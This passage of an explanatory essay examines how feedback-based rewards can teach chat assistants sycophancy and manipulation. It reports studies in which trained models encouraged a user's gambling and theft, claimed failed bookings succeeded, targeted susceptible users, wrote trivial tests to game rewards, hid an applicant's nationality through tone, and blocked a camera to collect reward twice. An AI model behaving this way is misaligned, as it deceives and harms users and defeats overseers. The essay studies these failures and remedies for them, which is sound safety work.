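To measure long-term outcomes, the company must also link a person's conversations over weeks, and a persona summarises what the person wrote in those conversations. Both can contain far more private information than a heart reaction to one reply. Jin and colleagues leave privacy-preserving personalisation to future work.

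## Which reward gives an assistant more reason to flatter or manipulate?

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early because users often gave hearts to goodbyes. That habit is mostly annoying, but rewards based on people's reactions can also teach an assistant to flatter or manipulate its users. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling people what they want to hear. Manipulation here means changing what a user believes, wants or reports to get a better score.

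Either kind of reward could encourage flattery or manipulation. If users rate each reply as they read it, the assistant earns more by pleasing them immediately, even if the reply harms them later. If the reward covers the whole conversation, early replies also get credit for their later effects, which can include making the user easier to satisfy.

### Lowering expectations before a rating

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter and judges it against what they expected. With quality and expectations on a scale from 0 to 10, their rating out of 5 is

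$$\text{rating} = 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{quality} - \text{expected quality}).$$

The assistant writes a letter of quality 7. After a normal opening message, the user expects an 8 and rates the letter 3.5. If the assistant instead opens by warning that letters for such jobs nearly always turn out badly, the user expects a 5 and rates the same letter 5. But the user dislikes the warning and rates it 3, compared with 4 for the normal opening. The assistant can also call the finished letter outstanding, which raises the letter's rating by 0.5 after a normal opening.

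| What training rewards | Gain from praising the letter | Gain from the gloomy warning |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply's own rating | +0.5 | −1 |
| The sum of both ratings | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| The letter's rating, credited to both replies | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Whether the user gets an interview | 0 | 0 |

The first three rewards all favour flattery. Only the second and third favour the warning, which costs a point when the user reads it and pays off one reply later. The second uses per-message ratings, so this incentive comes from how far ahead the credit extends, not from how often the user gives a rating. The last reward favours neither trick, because the employer sees only the letter. (If the praise stops the user from correcting a mistake, it even lowers that reward.)

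Rewarding a reply for its later effects can also discourage flattery. If an assistant assures a user that its code works, the user may rate that reply highly, then run the code and find that it fails. The failure counts against the assurance if the user rates the whole conversation, but not under myopic training. A longer horizon therefore helps if the user learns the truth before rating the conversation, but does harm if the assistant can use the extra time to influence the rating.

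### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

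OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The episode fits the argument against rewarding immediate approval. OpenAI describes training in which reward signals rate the model's response to a prompt, and it mentions no penalty for what that response leads to. But OpenAI published no experiment that removed the thumbs ratings and kept the other changes, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

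Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Choosing between models by users' approval has the same weakness as training on it, so the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem.

OpenAI then planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That could penalise flattery that users grow tired of. But users still report their own satisfaction, and a reward that covers several weeks reinforces anything that raises it, including making users depend on the assistant.

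### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to give harmful replies, despite its earlier safety training, when simulated users sometimes rewarded them. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the assistant.

| Setting | Situation | Assistant's replies | What the model learned |
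|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | 1 | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | 2 | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | 2 | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals their views | 1 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

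In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In a booking conversation, the model asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user gives up on the trip, the failed booking no longer matters to them, so the model has changed what they want instead of helping them get it.

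Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, so Williams and colleagues had only some of the therapy users reward such encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

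Invented ratings show why a developer could miss this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they rate good advice 5 out of 10 and encouragement 9, while other users rate good advice 7. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 6.96. Giving the susceptible users encouragement instead raises the average to 7.04. That 0.08 gain is enough for training to favor the switch, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

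At first, the model could identify susceptible users from a background note that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, it learned to use an arbitrary clue, the user's favourite colour, just as well. When both groups started with identical messages, the model had to work out which users were susceptible during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. A longer conversation can therefore give an assistant more opportunity to work out whom it can manipulate.

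The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests.
- They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

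Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

### One reply or the whole conversation?

Williams and colleagues assigned credit to whole conversations, but the conversations were very short. A simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers combined these scores into one for the conversation. They then trained the model to imitate the replies in the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations and avoid those in the lowest-scoring sixteenth.

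In the main therapy experiments, the assistant replied only once per conversation. The result with 2% susceptible users is therefore evidence about immediate approval, and it shows that targeted manipulation doesn't require a long horizon.

The action-advice setting includes the second incentive. The assistant's first reply affects whether the user does something harmful. A user who does it has a good experience and then rates the assistant more highly. But the researchers built that good experience into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

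They also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They suspect their algorithm was too weak and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. This prediction is reasonable, but their experiments don't confirm it.

### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

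*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, provides evidence about real users' ratings. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could undermine a person's judgement. In these conversations, the user may form false beliefs, let the assistant make moral judgements for them, or let it make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. The researchers call these risks disempowerment potential, because a risky conversation doesn't always cause harm.

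Severe cases are rare. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In some of these conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

To find out whether people like such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

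The ratings were also consistent with users penalising only the harm they notice. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average when it showed that a user had adopted a false belief.

Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so asking for one rating at the end doesn't avoid the problem. But the study has no ratings of alternative replies, so it can't show that people preferred the harmful reply to a better one in the same conversation. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

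Training a reward model on more than user ratings may weaken the incentive. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to provoke disempowering replies, then selected those that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model didn't reflect users' apparent preference for them, but using it didn't reduce them much either.

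Harm can also build up without any incentive to plan it. In most of the conversations that risked creating false beliefs, the problem escalated as users sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built further claims on it. An assistant with myopic training could produce the same pattern by agreeing a little more each time, even though no reply is rewarded for setting up the next.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method for removing the incentive to plan such effects. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the return that follows it, while MONA trains it on the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

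$$r_t + r^A_t$$

The approval $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without observing what the step leads to.

Jiang and colleagues' IterPO also trains single replies, but its Q-model learns from how conversations ended, so it would score the gloomy warning in the cover-letter example highly. A MONA overseer would approve the warning only if they believed it helped the user.

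Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA on three tasks. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, so the only difference was how far ahead each method optimized.

In the first task, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It is rewarded first for writing correct tests, whether or not they cover the whole problem, and then for how many of those tests the program passes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate, thorough tests.

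In the second task, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer in the artificial data. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly signal the nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.

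In the third task, a simple grid game, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera that ends the game after the first box, so it could collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

These experiments isolate the effect of far-sighted credit much better than those of Williams and colleagues. But none of them includes a user to flatter, and the two language-model tasks have only two steps. They support the idea that far-sighted training teaches models tricks that take several steps, though they don't measure how often models trained this way would manipulate people in conversation.

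### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

MONA gives up useful strategies along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it, so training with MONA would probably never have produced it. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

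MONA also does not prevent flattery within a single reply. If the overseer likes hearing that a letter is outstanding, the assistant has the same reason to praise it as before. If the overseer is the user, MONA is another way of rewarding immediate approval.

MONA's protection also depends on keeping real or simulated outcomes out of the overseer's score. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result was used as the overseer's score for the rewritten application. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality. When an assistant can exploit the final score, scoring its replies on simulated continuations, as CollabLLM does, also restores the incentive that MONA removes.

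### Can an overseer foresee a conversation?

An overseer of conversations faces the same difficulty as any rater of single replies. In the running example of the ambiguous request, even slightly pessimistic guesses made asking a question look worse than answering at once. If the overseer guessed this way, training with MONA would teach the assistant to answer at once, and 20 more conversations in every 100 would fail.

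The experimental evidence is mixed on how serious this is. Seeing the rest of the conversation helped the judge in Sotopia-RL but not the one in Shani and colleagues' simulated lessons. An overseer may find it easier to predict how a lesson with a familiar structure will go than a negotiation between people with private goals.

The overseer can take time and get help when judging each reply. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could commission research or consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. They also warn about relying on such forecasts. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

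A compromise is to give each step credit for the next few rewards and use the overseer's approval in place of all later ones. In the grid game, this worked well even when the approval was fairly inaccurate, though the cheating returned when the horizon was too long. In a conversation, a horizon of one further reply would let a clarifying question earn credit for the better answer that follows. But it would also reward the gloomy warning, because the warning raises the reward for the next reply too.

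For everyday requests, overseers probably undervalue useful questions more often than assistants plan several replies ahead to manipulate someone. Manipulation becomes a greater concern if people rely on the assistant for personal decisions and the developer can't check what happened afterwards.

### When the outcome belongs to the business

So far, a good outcome has meant one that is good for the user, but a sales assistant may have a different goal. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* at Meta, for an assistant that suggests messages to a business's staff. The assistant earns a reward of 1 when the customer says they will do what the business wants, such as buy something or share their contact details, and 0 otherwise.

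In one example, a customer tells a renovation company that they are thinking about updating their kitchen. The best suggestion is to ask about the customer's plans, so that the business can later present suitable offers and discounts. This may well help the customer too, but if the renovation would be a bad investment, the assistant gets no reward for helping them realise it.

This reward measures the business's success, so it could favour manipulation even if it were perfectly accurate. Staff can edit or reject each suggestion, but they also work for the business. Under far-sighted training, an early message that makes a customer feel rushed gets credit for the eventual sale. If customers rated each message, a pushy one would be more likely to lose reward, but a flattering one might still gain it.

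The interests of the business and its customers overlap more if the business waits for returns before counting a sale. In an invented example, a misleading pitch sells to 50% of customers, but 40% of buyers return the product. An honest pitch sells to 35%, and only 5% of buyers return it. The misleading pitch has more sales at the end of the chat, but after returns the honest one leads by about 33% to 30%. This reward still counts a sale as a success when customers overpay without realising it or would have been better off buying nothing.

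### Checking results instead of asking for approval

A developer can reduce flattery by rewarding a verified result that matters to the user. Complimenting the customer, for example, doesn't change the database that τ-bench checks. Rewarding such a result can credit the early replies that contributed to it without also rewarding the assistant for raising a rating.

Such checks are hardest to find where the risk is highest. A program can test whether code works, but not whether someone was right to leave their partner. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development.

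Hindsight ratings cover more of these cases, and in Liang and colleagues' shopping study they greatly reduced the harm from misleading advice. But Farquhar and colleagues object that ratings based on outcomes can reward multi-step tricks. This objection is weaker when the assistant can't influence the facts the rater later learns. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution, though it might still persuade the buyer to care less about it.

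A bigger problem is that users may never discover the truth. Most users who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude still held them and expressed no regret, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. Many of them might still give the conversation a thumbs-up if they rated it again a month later. A developer who uses hindsight ratings therefore has to give users reliable information before they rate, as Liang and colleagues did.
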